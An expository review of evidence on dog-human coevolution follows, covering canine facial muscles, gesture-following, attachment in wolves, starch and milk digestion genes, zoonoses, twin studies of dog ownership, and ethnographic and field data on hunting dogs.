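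The difference between dogs and wolves is therefore no longer good evidence that people caused the muscle to evolve, although people could still have selected for it. The ancestors of dogs might have lost the muscle along with other wolves and then regained it, which takes two changes instead of one. People's preferences could also have preserved a muscle that wolves were losing.

Selection may instead have altered how the muscles work. *Evolutionary divergence of facial muscle physiology between domestic dogs and wolves* (Burrows, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a small sample, dogs' facial muscles had more of the fibres that contract quickly, while wolves' had more of those that hold a contraction, as howling requires. Communication with people is one possible cause, but Burrows and colleagues also suggest barking, which needs fast muscles too.

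### Whether dogs use their eyebrows to communicate

In a 2017 experiment, dogs raised their eyebrows more when a person faced them than when the person had turned away, as one would expect if the movement were a signal. In *'Puppy Dog Eyes' Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021) trained 21 pet dogs, all Labradors except one Labrador cross, to wait at a booth for food or a toy. Either a woman inside the booth handed over the reward or a machine released it. The dogs raised their eyebrows more when no one was in the booth, and only 6 per cent of the eyebrow raises occurred without an eye movement.

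All the dogs encountered the machine first, so its novelty may have made them look around more. Even so, the close link between eyebrow raising and eye movement offers a simple explanation for the 2017 result. A dog looking up at a face will raise its eyebrows whether or not it is trying to communicate. People may still respond to the expression, which could favour some dogs over others even if dogs never make it to communicate.

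*Differences in dogs' and wolves' human-directed greeting behaviour* (Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues, 2025) compared the species under fairer conditions. The team filmed 11 hand-raised wolves and 11 hand-raised dogs at the Wolf Science Center while familiar women greeted them through a fence for a minute. The dogs raised their inner eyebrows for longer than the wolves. But the team also filmed the women, whose facial expressions were more frequent, more intense and more positive when they greeted dogs, even though their work as staff, students and researchers required them to treat both species as similarly as possible.

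Capitain and colleagues could not tell whether the women were responding to the animals or the other way around. If people have smiled more at the dogs throughout the animals' lives, then the dogs and wolves were raised differently, even with the same routine and enclosure. This problem affects every study of hand-raised wolves in which people know which species they are handling.

Dogs' faces have not become more informative in general either. *Domestication constrains the ability of dogs to convey emotions via facial expressions* (Hobkirk and Twiss, 2024) found that facial movements distinguished nine emotional states in captive wolves. The same method worked less well for rescue dogs, whose skulls and faces have been reshaped by breeding.

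### Puppies that follow a pointing finger

Researchers usually test whether an animal understands human gestures by hiding food in one of two containers and pointing to the right one. *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (Salomons et al., 2021) tested puppies' memory, self-control and understanding of gestures, among other things. The preprint describes 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies, an unusually large number of wolves, all between 5 and 18 weeks old.

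The dog puppies were more attracted to people than the wolf puppies were, made more eye contact and followed gestures more skilfully. The two species were about equally attracted to objects and did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control, so the dogs weren't simply cleverer or more mature. Upbringing is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the wolf puppies had had much more human contact than the dogs.

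The result leaves open whether dog puppies understand gestures better or just pay more attention to the person making them. A wolf puppy that avoids people will miss the gesture even if it could have understood it. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi, Győri and colleagues, 2009) reports similar behavior in wolves, which took longer than dogs to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with the handler. The wolf pups also bit her more. Even so, eight-week-old wolves and dogs did equally well when the finger was close to the container. At four months, dogs did markedly better when it was farther away.

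Wolves seem to catch up with dogs by adulthood. *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* (2017) tested 11 wolves, 12 dogs living in packs and 10 pet dogs. All three groups used a person's communicative cues to find food more often than chance would predict, and their scores did not differ significantly. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the results show that adult wolves can learn to use such cues. Domestication therefore appears to have made the skill develop earlier by making puppies more interested in people, as Salomons and colleagues propose.

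The evidence on eye contact is more consistent. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* (2024), a study of dog puppies aged six to seven weeks, reviews earlier comparisons and reports that dogs look at people more than wolves of the same age and upbringing. In one common test, researchers give the animal a puzzle it can't solve and time how long it looks at a person. This may exaggerate the difference, because wolves tend to persist with the puzzle longer, which leaves them less time to look up.

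### Attachment in hand-raised wolves

Psychologists say an infant is attached to a particular person if it seeks out that person when distressed (using them as a "safe haven") and explores more confidently when they are nearby (using them as a "secure base"). The standard test, the Strange Situation, puts the infant under mild stress by having the caregiver and a stranger come and go.

In 2005, József Topál and colleagues gave a version of this test to wolves and dogs that people had raised individually at home. At 16 weeks, the dogs treated their owner differently from a stranger, but the wolves didn't. Topál's team suggested that dogs had evolved the capacity for attachment to people during domestication. But the wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months before the test, while the dogs still lived with the people who had raised them.

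Hansen Wheat and colleagues avoided that difference by raising 10 wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies from the age of 10 days in identical rooms and enclosures, with caregivers present day and night for the first two months. At 23 weeks, each animal spent seven two-minute episodes with the woman who had spent most time with it, with a stranger, with both, or alone. Both wolves and dogs greeted the familiar woman more than the stranger, had more physical contact with her, followed her more when she left, and explored more when she was there.

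The species did differ in some ways. The dogs more strongly preferred to follow the familiar woman, because the wolves often followed the stranger out as well. The wolves also paced a lot, and they crouched and tucked their tails when the stranger came in, while the dogs showed no measurable fear of her.

Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál disputed this conclusion in *Comment on "Human-directed attachment behaviour in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation"* (2023). They objected that the animals shared caregivers instead of each having its own, and that they already knew the test room, so it may not have caused the stress that brings out attachment. The dogs came from only two litters. A wolf that is afraid of a stranger will also prefer almost anyone else, so a preference for the familiar woman is necessary for attachment but doesn't establish it.

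Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2023) replied in *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions* that the pacing proved the wolves were stressed, and that raising wolves singly would be unethical. They also argued that a few wolves are enough to refute a claim that only dogs have a trait. That is true in principle, but only if the test measured attachment, which is the point in dispute.

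The wolves paced less when the familiar woman returned than when they were alone, so fear of the stranger can't be the whole explanation. But they also paced less at her second return than in the first episode, when she was there too, so her return, or the play she then offered, may have calmed them more than her presence did.

*Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler* (2020) reports that wolves in an unfamiliar place showed distress and sought contact when their handler left. In most cases the handler hadn't raised the wolf, which suggests that wolves can form such bonds after infancy. Gácsi and colleagues reply that a wolf may associate its handler with going for a walk. It is unsettled whether wolves meet every criterion for attachment, but they clearly can form lasting preferences for individual people. Wolves differ more clearly from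 dogs in their fear of strangers.

### Genes for extreme sociability

That difference may be partly genetic. In 2017, vonHoldt and colleagues linked dogs' friendliness to structural variants, which are stretches of DNA that have been gained, lost or rearranged. These variants are more common in dogs than in wolves, and they lie in genes associated with Williams-Beuren syndrome, a human condition whose features include an exaggerated drive to seek social contact. The finding supports the hypothesis that domestication favoured "hypersociability", an unusually strong and indiscriminate interest in company.

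This association doesn't establish that the variants make dogs friendly. Dogs and wolves differ at many places in the genome, including the genes for digesting starch, so a variant can be typical of dogs without affecting how they behave towards people. The human parallel, Williams-Beuren syndrome, is a rare disorder rather than an adaptation to living with dogs. At most, the overlap suggests that similar genes influence sociability in both species, as one would expect of two mammals.

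Hypersociability doesn't fully explain how the dogs at the Wolf Science Center behaved either. They stayed near people for longer than the wolves did, but both species spent more time with a woman they had bonded with than with one they only knew. The dogs also kept their ears lowered or rotated for longer, which canids do when they are submissive or uncertain. Capitain and colleagues suggest that some dogs may stay close because they defer to people, while wolves approach only when they want to. If they are right, domestication made dogs more compliant as well as more sociable.

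### Wolf sociality turned towards people

Wolves hunt, defend territory and raise pups together, so they already had much of what makes dogs useful companions. In *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation* (2015), Friederike Range and Zsófia Virányi argue that cooperation between dogs and people grew out of cooperation between wolves, an idea they call the Canine Cooperation Hypothesis. It implies that dogs only had to become readier to accept people as partners, not more tolerant or attentive in general.

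Dogs seem to cooperate less with one another than wolves do. According to *Back to the Future* (Cordoni and Palagi, 2019), low-ranking captive wolves challenge higher-ranking wolves for food and get some, whereas low-ranking dogs keep away. In a study of four captive packs, wolves made peace after fights, while dogs avoided their opponents. Dogs that live on human food don't need one another the way wolves in a pack do, so dogs may have become less cooperative with each other than their ancestors were, and more cooperative with people.

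Current evidence suggests that dogs inherited most of their social traits from their wolf ancestors. These probably include the eyebrow muscle and the abilities to bond with a person and learn from human gestures. The traits most likely to be new in dogs are an early interest in people, frequent eye contact, ease with strangers and perhaps deference. These are changes in when, how readily and towards whom dogs use abilities that wolves also have, but their practical effect may still be large. Even a carefully hand-raised wolf may grow up to fear visitors, while a dog raised with far less effort will accept strangers.

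Because wolves can bond with people, the bond between people and dogs isn't evidence that either species evolved to form it. The traits new to dogs are better evidence of coevolution, since they suggest that living around people changed dogs genetically. But they don't show that people changed genetically too, because dogs that were easier to handle would have let more people keep them with less trouble even if people had stayed the same.

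## What changed in human genes

If dogs changed people genetically, as strict coevolution requires, the change should show up in human DNA. Humans have evolved since they began keeping animals, but the best-documented case involves cattle, sheep and goats rather than dogs. That case suggests roughly how much evidence a claim about dogs would need.

### Digesting milk in adulthood

Milk contains lactose, a sugar that the small intestine can't absorb whole. Infants produce lactase, an enzyme that splits lactose into two simpler sugars. Most people, like other mammals, stop making much lactase after early childhood. If they then drink milk, the lactose passes into the colon, where bacteria ferment it and often cause pain, bloating and diarrhoea. Some people keep producing lactase as adults, a trait called lactase persistence.

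In Europe, lactase persistence comes mainly from a change to a single DNA letter about 14,000 letters away from the lactase gene. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* explains that this variant keeps lactase production from falling after weaning, and that one copy from either parent is enough. Different variants in the same stretch of DNA have the same effect in Arab and African populations.

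Dairying probably came before lactase persistence, because the trait arose separately in several places. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* describes a broad consensus on this order and cites evidence that people in Turkey and Britain used milk before the trait was common there. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* points out that they could have eaten much of it as cheese or yogurt, which contain less lactose.

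### How fast a variant can spread

A small advantage can transform a population within a few thousand years. Suppose that each copy of a variant multiplies its carrier's fitness by 1.04, so that for every 100 copies of the ordinary version that reach the next generation, an equal number of copies of the new one leave 104. If p is the variant's share of all copies in the population, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and these odds grow by the same factor every generation:

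odds after n generations = starting odds × 1.04ⁿ.

A variant at 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99, and one at 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1. To get from the first to the second, the odds have to grow 99-fold, so

n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.04 = 4.595 ÷ 0.0392 ≈ 117 generations.

At 28 years to a generation, that is about 3,300 years. Weaker selection takes much longer.

| Advantage per copy | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years |
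|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 12,900 |
| 2% | 232 | 6,500 |
| 4% | 117 | 3,300 |

A variant takes about as long to rise from a frequency of 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent as from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, so it can be under selection for thousands of years while remaining too rare for archaeologists to find. The real lactase variant differs from the example in that a single copy is enough to digest milk. A second copy adds little, so the spread slows once most people have one.

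### Milk, famine and disease

The traditional explanation for the variant's spread is that people who could digest milk were better nourished and had more children. Their descendants relied more on milk, which would have made the variant even more valuable. To test this, Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, collected measurements of 6,899 animal-fat residues in broken pots from 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500. They used carbon isotopes to tell milk fat from other fat.

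People used milk across most of Europe from the beginning of farming, with the puzzling exception of Greece, but almost none of them had the variant. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant did not become common until about 2000 BC. The team estimated its advantage at 1 to 6.3 per cent per generation in the British Isles, where they had few ancient carriers to count, and 0.7 to 2.1 per cent in Mediterranean Europe.

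They then modelled the variant's rise in the DNA of about 1,800 ancient people. If milk's food value drove selection, the variant should have spread faster where and when people used more milk. But a model that included the amount of milk fat in the pots fitted the DNA no better than one with constant selection.

Data from living people support the same conclusion. In the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people, 92 per cent of those without the variant mainly drank cow's milk, compared with 93 per cent of those with it. The variant had no meaningful effect on how long people lived or how many children they had. In China, where few people have lactase persistence, milk consumption has grown more than 25-fold in five decades.

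Evershed's team therefore proposed that milk did serious harm only to people already in danger. The diarrhoea it can cause is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill a starving child, and when the harvest failed, fresh milk may have been the only food left. In a second version of the idea, the fluid loss made infections deadlier in crowded, dirty settlements. The team used swings in population size to represent famine and settlement density to represent exposure to disease. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable under the famine model, and 284 times more probable under the disease model, than under constant selection.

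Those ratios compare models with each other and do not give the odds that famine or disease was the cause, because anything else that varied with population size would fit about as well. A model in which selection varied with sunlight also fit better than one with constant selection, which is consistent with an older theory that milk supplied calcium to northerners who were short of vitamin D. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* supports a version of that theory, because it found selection on genes related to vitamin D in the same period. But carriers of the lactose tolerance variant in the UK Biobank have neither more vitamin D nor denser bones than other people. None of these theories easily explains the Mongolian steppe, where people drink a great deal of milk although lactose tolerance has never been common (Callaway 2022, *How Humans' Ability to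 Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*).

Whatever the exact cause, milking animals changed human genes, which makes it a good example of gene–culture coevolution. But this change doesn't show that people gained from cattle. The variant spread because people who could digest milk left more descendants than neighbours who couldn't, which doesn't establish that people with cattle did better than people without them. If the famine theory is right, some of the variant's advantage came from protecting people against harm caused by milk itself.

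### Diseases from livestock

Herds also exposed people to new infections. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched for microbial DNA in the teeth and bones of 1,313 people from the past 37,000 years. They found some infections that pass between people, including hepatitis B, in Siberia almost 10,000 years ago, but found microbes that people catch from animals only from about 6,500 years ago. These microbes peaked about 5,000 years ago, as herders from the steppe spread across Eurasia.

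People in the Fertile Crescent had been managing livestock for more than 3,000 years before the first of these infections. This may be because animal diseases became a regular danger only once herding was widespread. Earlier infections may also have gone undetected, because the method misses many. It works best for microbes that reach high levels in the blood, and it can't detect viruses whose genes are made of RNA, such as measles. The team also couldn't reliably identify brucellosis, a disease people catch from sheep, goats and cattle, although *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* mentions a sheep that had it 8,000 years ago.

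An infection from an animal didn't necessarily come from a domestic one. One of the earliest cases was a hunter-gatherer in Denmark with a gut infection that boar and deer carry as well as cattle. Researchers have begun to trace the sources by looking for the same microbes in animal remains. *Probing the zooarchaeological record across time and space for ancient pathogen DNA* reports signs of 29 microbial species in 346 animal bones and teeth.

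There is good evidence that human immune genes changed over the same period. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people spanning 18,000 years and from 6,438 modern people. For each variant, they tested whether knowing when a person lived helped predict its frequency after allowing for ancestry. This separates selection from migration, which can also make a variant more common. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted, far more than any earlier study had found.

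Variants that affect blood, immunity and inflammation were strongly over-represented among those under selection, and selection on them was more intense in the Bronze Age than before farming. Akbari's team suggest new diets, larger populations and life alongside domestic animals as possible reasons. These are hard to separate because all three came with farming.

DNA may reveal little about why a variant became more or less common. One example is an immune variant in the gene *TYK2*. People with two copies are highly susceptible to tuberculosis, but the variant's frequency rose from almost zero to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent. Presumably it first protected people from some other disease and became harmful as tuberculosis spread, but nobody knows what the other disease was or whether it came from an animal.

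### Starch in dogs and people

Dogs and people have both evolved to digest more starch, which at first looks like the two-way change that dairying doesn't show. In 2013, Axelsson and colleagues compared dog and wolf genomes and identified 36 regions that domestication seemed to have altered. *Copy number variations in AMY2B gene and amylase activity* describes three starch-digestion genes that they highlighted. The best known, *AMY2B*, codes for pancreatic amylase, an enzyme that breaks starch into sugars.

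A genome can hold several copies of such a gene, and more copies usually mean more enzyme. According to *The Australian dingo*, wolves have two to eight copies of *AMY2B*, and about 60 per cent have only two. Modern dog breeds have two to 34. Each extra copy raises amylase activity in the blood by about 5.4 per cent, so a dog with ten copies would have roughly 50 per cent more activity than one with two.

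*Diet adaptation in dog reflects spread of prehistoric agriculture* (Arendt, Cairns and colleagues, 2016) examined whether the extra copies came with domestication or later, with farming. Of the 37 dogs in the survey that still had only two copies, 22 were dingoes and 10 were indigenous sled dogs. The people these dogs lived with traditionally hunted, fished and gathered. Ancient DNA also suggests that selection for more copies began somewhat more than 7,000 years ago, long after the first known dogs. The extra copies therefore seem to be an adaptation to farmers' food rather than to living with people alone.

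People have extra amylase genes too, though mainly a different one, *AMY1*, which makes the amylase in saliva. Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus*, counted amylase gene copies in 4,292 people from 147 populations. *AMY1* varied most, and populations that traditionally farmed had more copies of it than those that fished, hunted or herded. In 533 ancient genomes from western Eurasia, versions of the amylase region with extra copies rapidly became more common over the past 12,000 years.

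| | Dogs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gene with the largest gain | *AMY2B*, active in the pancreas | *AMY1*, active in the salivary glands |
| Copies per individual today | 2 to 34 | 2 to 20 |
| Copies in close relatives | Usually 2 in wolves | 2 in Neanderthals |
| When extra copies were spreading | From more than 7,000 years ago | Over the past 12,000 years in western Eurasia |

Farming probably doesn't fully explain why some people have many copies of *AMY1*. The gene was first duplicated more than 279,000 years ago, so selection could act on variation that existed long before farming. *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation* infers that high copy numbers existed in Japan before rice farming, based on two ancient people with about nine and ten copies. People could also have eaten starch from wild plants.

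None of this requires dogs to have affected people. Grain was a new food for both species, and each adapted to it. *Effects of salivary amylase gene copy number on metabolic health* reports that mice, rats and pigs also gained extra amylase genes independently, so a species can share this adaptation with people without having caused it in them. People did contribute to the change in dogs, by growing the grain. To show that dogs contributed to the change in people, researchers would have to find that dogs made starch digestion more valuable to their owners. No evidence suggests that they did, so the human change, at least, is parallel evolution.

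Gut bacteria may have helped dogs digest starch before the dogs' own genes adapted. In 2021, Rampelli and colleagues examined DNA in the preserved faeces of Bronze Age dogs from Italy. *Dogs and Human Evolution*, a 2026 article on Anthropology.net, reports that these dogs didn't yet have the extra amylase genes, but their gut microbes produced much more amylase than those of modern dogs. Kyle Smith, in the 2026 review *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs*, interprets this to mean that the microbes first made starch worth eating, and selection on the dogs' genes followed.

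Smith's sequence is plausible for these dogs, but other ancient dogs had up to 20 copies of the gene, so the timing must have differed from place to place. Smith suggests something similar happened with people and milk. Milk drinkers without lactase persistence have more *Bifidobacterium*, a gut bacterium that can break down lactose, which may be one reason so many of them tolerate milk.

Smith proposes more broadly that dogs can help anthropologists understand human adaptation. The article on Anthropology.net objects that dogs provide good evidence about human history but weak independent tests of how humans adapt, because they share so much of their owners' lives.

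### Genes under selection in both species

Wang and colleagues' 2013 paper, *The genomics of selection in dogs and the parallel evolution between dogs and humans*, extended the comparison beyond starch. They sequenced wolves, Chinese village dogs and dogs of several breeds, and identified genes that selection seemed to have changed in dogs. Many of these also appeared on lists of genes selected in humans. The overlap was clearest in genes involved in digestion and metabolism, the nervous system, and cancer.

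Some overlap is bound to occur by chance. The expected number of shared genes is

(genes on the first list × genes on the second list) ÷ all genes,

so if 300 genes on one list and 1,000 on the other were random picks from 20,000, about 15 would match. Genes that are easy to study, or that evolve quickly in most mammals, will match more often than that.

The lists are also less reliable than they looked. *Ancient European dog genomes reveal continuity since the Early Neolithic* re-examined the 36 regions that Axelsson's team had identified and confirmed only 18 once the sample included village dogs. The others probably reflect the creation of modern breeds. In humans, Akbari and colleagues checked 38 sites from earlier studies of selection in western Eurasia and found that 20 didn't meet their threshold, mostly because those studies hadn't fully allowed for mixing between populations.

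Even a perfect list of shared genes wouldn't establish coevolution, because dogs and people shared food, crowded villages and diseases, which could have led to the same changes in each species independently. Wang's team was therefore right to use the term "parallel evolution" in their title. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) prefer "convergent" in *Convergent evolution of dogs and humans*, which presents dogs as a model for studying human social behaviour and mental health. Dogs could be useful for that even if they never influenced human evolution.

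### The missing variant

Nobody has shown that any human genetic variant spread because of life with dogs. Akbari's team mention domestic animals, but not dogs specifically, as a possible cause of selection on immunity. The cause of selection at many of their 479 sites is unknown.

Lack of time can't be the reason, because dogs have lived with people for at least 15,000 years. The typical variant in that study had an advantage of 0.86 per cent, and by the calculation above it would need about that long, or 540 generations, to rise in frequency from 1 to 50 per cent. Selection over such a period is also easier to detect now than when researchers had only a few hundred ancient genomes.

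Still, the search so far could easily have missed an effect of dogs. The test is designed to detect variants whose frequency changed in the same direction everywhere, and dogs may have mattered a great deal to Arctic hunters and very little to Mediterranean farmers. The data are also thinnest for the period when dogs first spread. Akbari's team calculate that genomes from people who lived more than 8,000 years ago would add the most power to detect selection. Fondness for animals also probably depends on many variants with tiny effects, and variants linked to behaviour were not clearly over-represented among those under selection.

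Researchers could link lactase persistence to dairying because they knew which gene was involved and what it did, had chemical traces of milk in ancient pots, and could compare populations in which different variants had produced the same trait. They have not even identified a human gene that changed in response to dogs. A plausible candidate might be a variant that protects against a parasite dogs carry, or one that makes people more willing to look after animals. Researchers would then have to rule out farming as the cause of its spread.

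### Dog ownership in Swedish twins

*Evidence of large genetic influences on dog ownership* (Fall, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, 2019), a twin study, is the closest anyone has come to linking human genes with dogs. It matched the Swedish Twin Registry with the country's dog registers for 2001 to 2016. About one in ten of the 85,542 twins had registered a dog.

Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If genes influence a trait, identical twins should be more alike. A rough estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for, is

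heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins).

Among women, the correlation in dog ownership was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 46 per cent. Among men, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.30, which gives 44 per cent. The published estimates, 57 per cent for women and 51 per cent for men, are higher because they come from a model that leaves out any effect of growing up in the same home. A model that includes this effect gives 50 per cent for women and 48 per cent for men, with wide margins of error.

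These percentages describe differences among modern Swedes. They don't mean that half of any one person's decision to get a dog is genetic, and they might be quite different in a society where every household has a dog. The estimates also assume that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. If identical twins live nearer each other or copy each other more, the estimates will overstate the influence of genes.

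Heritability also doesn't show whether selection has acted. Fall's team state that their results are not firm evidence of selection, and that strong selection tends to reduce heritability, because a favoured variant that has spread to everyone no longer contributes to differences between people. The relevant genes may also have little to do with dogs in particular. They could affect conscientiousness, say, or how much someone likes being outdoors, and selection could have acted on them for other reasons. The study does suggest that people vary genetically in ways that influence whether they keep a dog, so selection could have acted on that variation if dog owners once raised more children.

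Gong, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic architecture of dog ownership*, looked for the genes involved by testing millions of common variants in 97,552 people from Sweden, Norway and the United Kingdom. They found none significantly linked to owning a dog. In the Swedish twins, common variants together accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in ownership, but when the team added the other groups, the figure fell to 1.8 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The figure was similarly low, at 3.1 per cent, among customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe.

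Part of the gap between these figures and the twin estimates may come from how the studies defined an owner. The Swedish registers record the person responsible for the dog, whereas some of the other surveys recorded only whether the home had a dog, which someone else may have chosen to get. Rare variants and very small effects are also hard to detect in a study of this size, and the twin estimates may be too high.

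Fall's team had proposed testing for selection by comparing the relevant genes in populations that had depended on dogs to different degrees, then tracing those genes back through ancient DNA. Researchers can't begin this test until they know which variants to look for, and Gong's team found none.

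## Who gains and who decides: field studies, ethnography and breeding records

Ancient bones and DNA provide little evidence on whether people gained from dogs or who controlled the relationship, but studies of living dogs provide more. Researchers need to measure benefit and control separately, because a hunter may depend on a dog he barely feeds, and an owner may closely control a dog that takes more from the household than it gives. Field researchers seldom count surviving descendants, so most of the evidence on benefit concerns food, safety or work.

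### Dogs in 144 cultures

In *Dog-Human Coevolution* (2020), Chambers, Quinlan and colleagues searched a large archive of ethnographic writing for mentions of dogs in traditional societies. They coded about 8,000 paragraphs and analysed the work of 844 ethnographers in 144 cultures. They gave each ethnographer's text a point for every practice or belief it mentioned from three lists.

| Scale | Items | Examples | Average score |
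|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs' usefulness to people | 14 | Hunting, herding, hauling, guarding, meat, skins | 1.5 |
| People's usefulness to dogs | 9 | Feeding, medical care, shelter, refuse to scavenge | 1.2 |
| Dogs as persons | 11 | Names, souls, kinship, burial and mourning | 0.64 |

The scales for dogs' usefulness to people and people's usefulness to dogs had a correlation of 0.77. Some items, such as hunting together, count towards both, but the correlation remained substantial when the team removed the overlap. This is consistent with mutual benefit but doesn't establish it, mainly because the first scale counts eating dogs and trading their skins, so a culture can score well on it at the dogs' expense. Neither scale measures survival or reproduction.

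The team then looked for conditions that predicted high scores, using a model of the form

expected score = exp(a + b₁ × temperature + b₂ × hunting + …),

in which one step up in a predictor multiplies the expected score by exp(b). The table converts their coefficients into these multipliers.

| Predictor | Dogs' usefulness | People's usefulness | Dogs as persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step warmer on an 8-point scale | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
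| One step from farming towards hunting | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.12 (not significant) |
| One step more reliance on livestock | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Text links dogs with men | 1.55 | 1.37 | 1.63 |
| Text links dogs with women | 1.55 | 2.27 | 3.20 |

Heat probably matters because dogs overheat when they run. All three scores rose with the local burden of disease until it was somewhat above average, then fell, perhaps because the risk of catching a disease from a dog began to outweigh the dog's usefulness. That risk can be serious, as it is for the Turkana of Kenya, who live in close contact with their dogs and have the world's highest incidence of dog-tapeworm infection.

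The low scores in herding societies surprised the team, since dogs guard and drive livestock. The researchers suggest that guard dogs spend their time with the herd rather than with people. The team also expected dogs to be more useful where theft and violence were common, but the data did not support this, though people in more warlike societies were somewhat more likely to treat dogs as persons.

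The result for women attracted the most attention, but it is also the most open to doubt. Temperature and subsistence came from separate data, whereas the links with men and women came from the same texts as the scores. One sentence about a woman feeding and petting her dog therefore counts as both a link with women and two acts of care. The coding also treats a practice as absent if the text doesn't mention it. Most texts mention only one or two practices, so an ethnographer fond of dogs could raise all three scores by writing more about them. The team allowed for the length of each text but not for the writer's interests, which it had no way to measure.

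Chira and colleagues (2023), in *Function predicts how people treat their dogs in a global sample*, used similar records from 124 societies. Hunting was the most common job for dogs, and societies that kept dogs for hunting were more likely to treat them as persons.

Treating a dog as a person doesn't guarantee its safety. The Nuaulu of Indonesia give proper names to dogs and to no other animals, yet they may leave an injured or poorly performing dog to die. Among the Copper Inuit of Canada, dogs hauled sledges, found seals' breathing holes and helped hunt polar bears. One writer reported that a hunter would rather lose a relative than a dog, because he couldn't hunt or trap without his team. In a north Indian village around 1930, people rarely fed the dogs, which stole food and lived on waste. The Inuit case looks like mutualism, while the village dogs may have been commensals or mild parasites.

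### Hunting dogs on five continents

Ethnographies can't show how a particular dog and its owner behave together, so for *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* (2026), Bräuer, Bender and colleagues gave six behavioural tests and a questionnaire to at least 30 pairs of hunting dogs and owners in each of five countries: Vanuatu, Mongolia, Madagascar, Peru and Germany.

The owners gave similar answers. All enjoyed having their dog around at least some of the time, and over 90 per cent in every country felt they could rely on it at least sometimes. Owners in Peru were more likely to regret having a dog and rated the relationship lower, perhaps because hunters there sometimes go out without dogs and so may need them less.

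The clearest difference was in how well people read their dogs. In one test, the owner had to work out from the dog's behaviour where food was hidden, with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. Owners in Vanuatu succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent in Madagascar, 56 in Germany, 48 in Mongolia and 43 in Peru. The dogs' behaviour seemed similar everywhere. Men in Vanuatu follow their dogs through dense forest to hunt wild pigs, and a hunter who misreads his dog goes home without meat, so they have evidently learned to read dogs unusually well.

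The similarities are less certain than the paper's title implies. Dogs followed a pointing finger more often than chance in three countries, but not clearly in Vanuatu or in Peru, where only eight dogs completed valid trials. Samples of this size can also miss moderate differences. Bräuer and colleagues had expected dogs with closer bonds to do better in the tests, but the bond predicted only one of 14 measures, whether the dog approached a strange object with its owner. Every dog in the study was a hunting dog with an owner, so the results may not apply to the many dogs that don't work and have no home.

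### Meat per hour

The weight of meat a hunter brings home is stronger evidence that his dog helps him than his opinion of the dog. For *Hunting with Dogs in Nicaragua*, Koster (2008) accompanied Mayangna and Miskito hunters into the rainforest and recorded the results of other trips over a year. The dogs spread out and bark when they find an animal, which often bolts into a hollow trunk or a burrow. The hunters then block the exits, dig or chop their way in, and kill the animal with a machete.

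Dogs also waste time. A hunter can't tell what his dogs are chasing until he catches up with them, and he has no command that will make them give up a chase. Koster adapted a standard model of foraging to include this cost:

calories per hour = Σ(λ × e) ÷ (1 + Σ(λ × h) + Σ(λ × d)).

For each kind of prey, λ is the number of encounters per hour of searching, e is the average number of calories it yields, h is the time the hunter spends pursuing and preparing it, and d is the time he spends catching up with the dogs or waiting for them. He can avoid h by refusing poor prey, but he loses d whenever the dogs chase something. With Koster's figures, an hour of searching leads to about 19 minutes of pursuit and butchery and another 6 minutes of waiting for the dogs or catching up with them.

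In return, the dogs find far more game. Hunters with dogs came across agoutis, rodents weighing three or four kilograms, nine times as often as hunters without dogs. But dogs made little difference to encounters with deer or collared peccaries and were little help with game birds.

| Equipment | Trips | Kilograms per hunter-hour | The same without trips that killed tapirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 142 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
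| Rifles | 49 | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Dogs and rifles | 97 | 2.39 | 1.03 |

The advantage of combining dogs and rifles came almost entirely from a few tapirs, which weigh up to 300 kilograms. A statistical test that limited the tapirs' influence found no consistent difference between the three methods. Dogs therefore did about as well as a modern firearm and cost much less. A second-hand rifle could cost more than $150, while no one in the study had paid more than about $24 for a dog.

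However, the study compares dogs with rifles, whereas the question for domestication is what a hunter with hand weapons gains from a dog. It also leaves out the food dogs need between hunts. Still, about three-quarters of households had no rifle, so their alternative to a dog was probably much worse than the table suggests.

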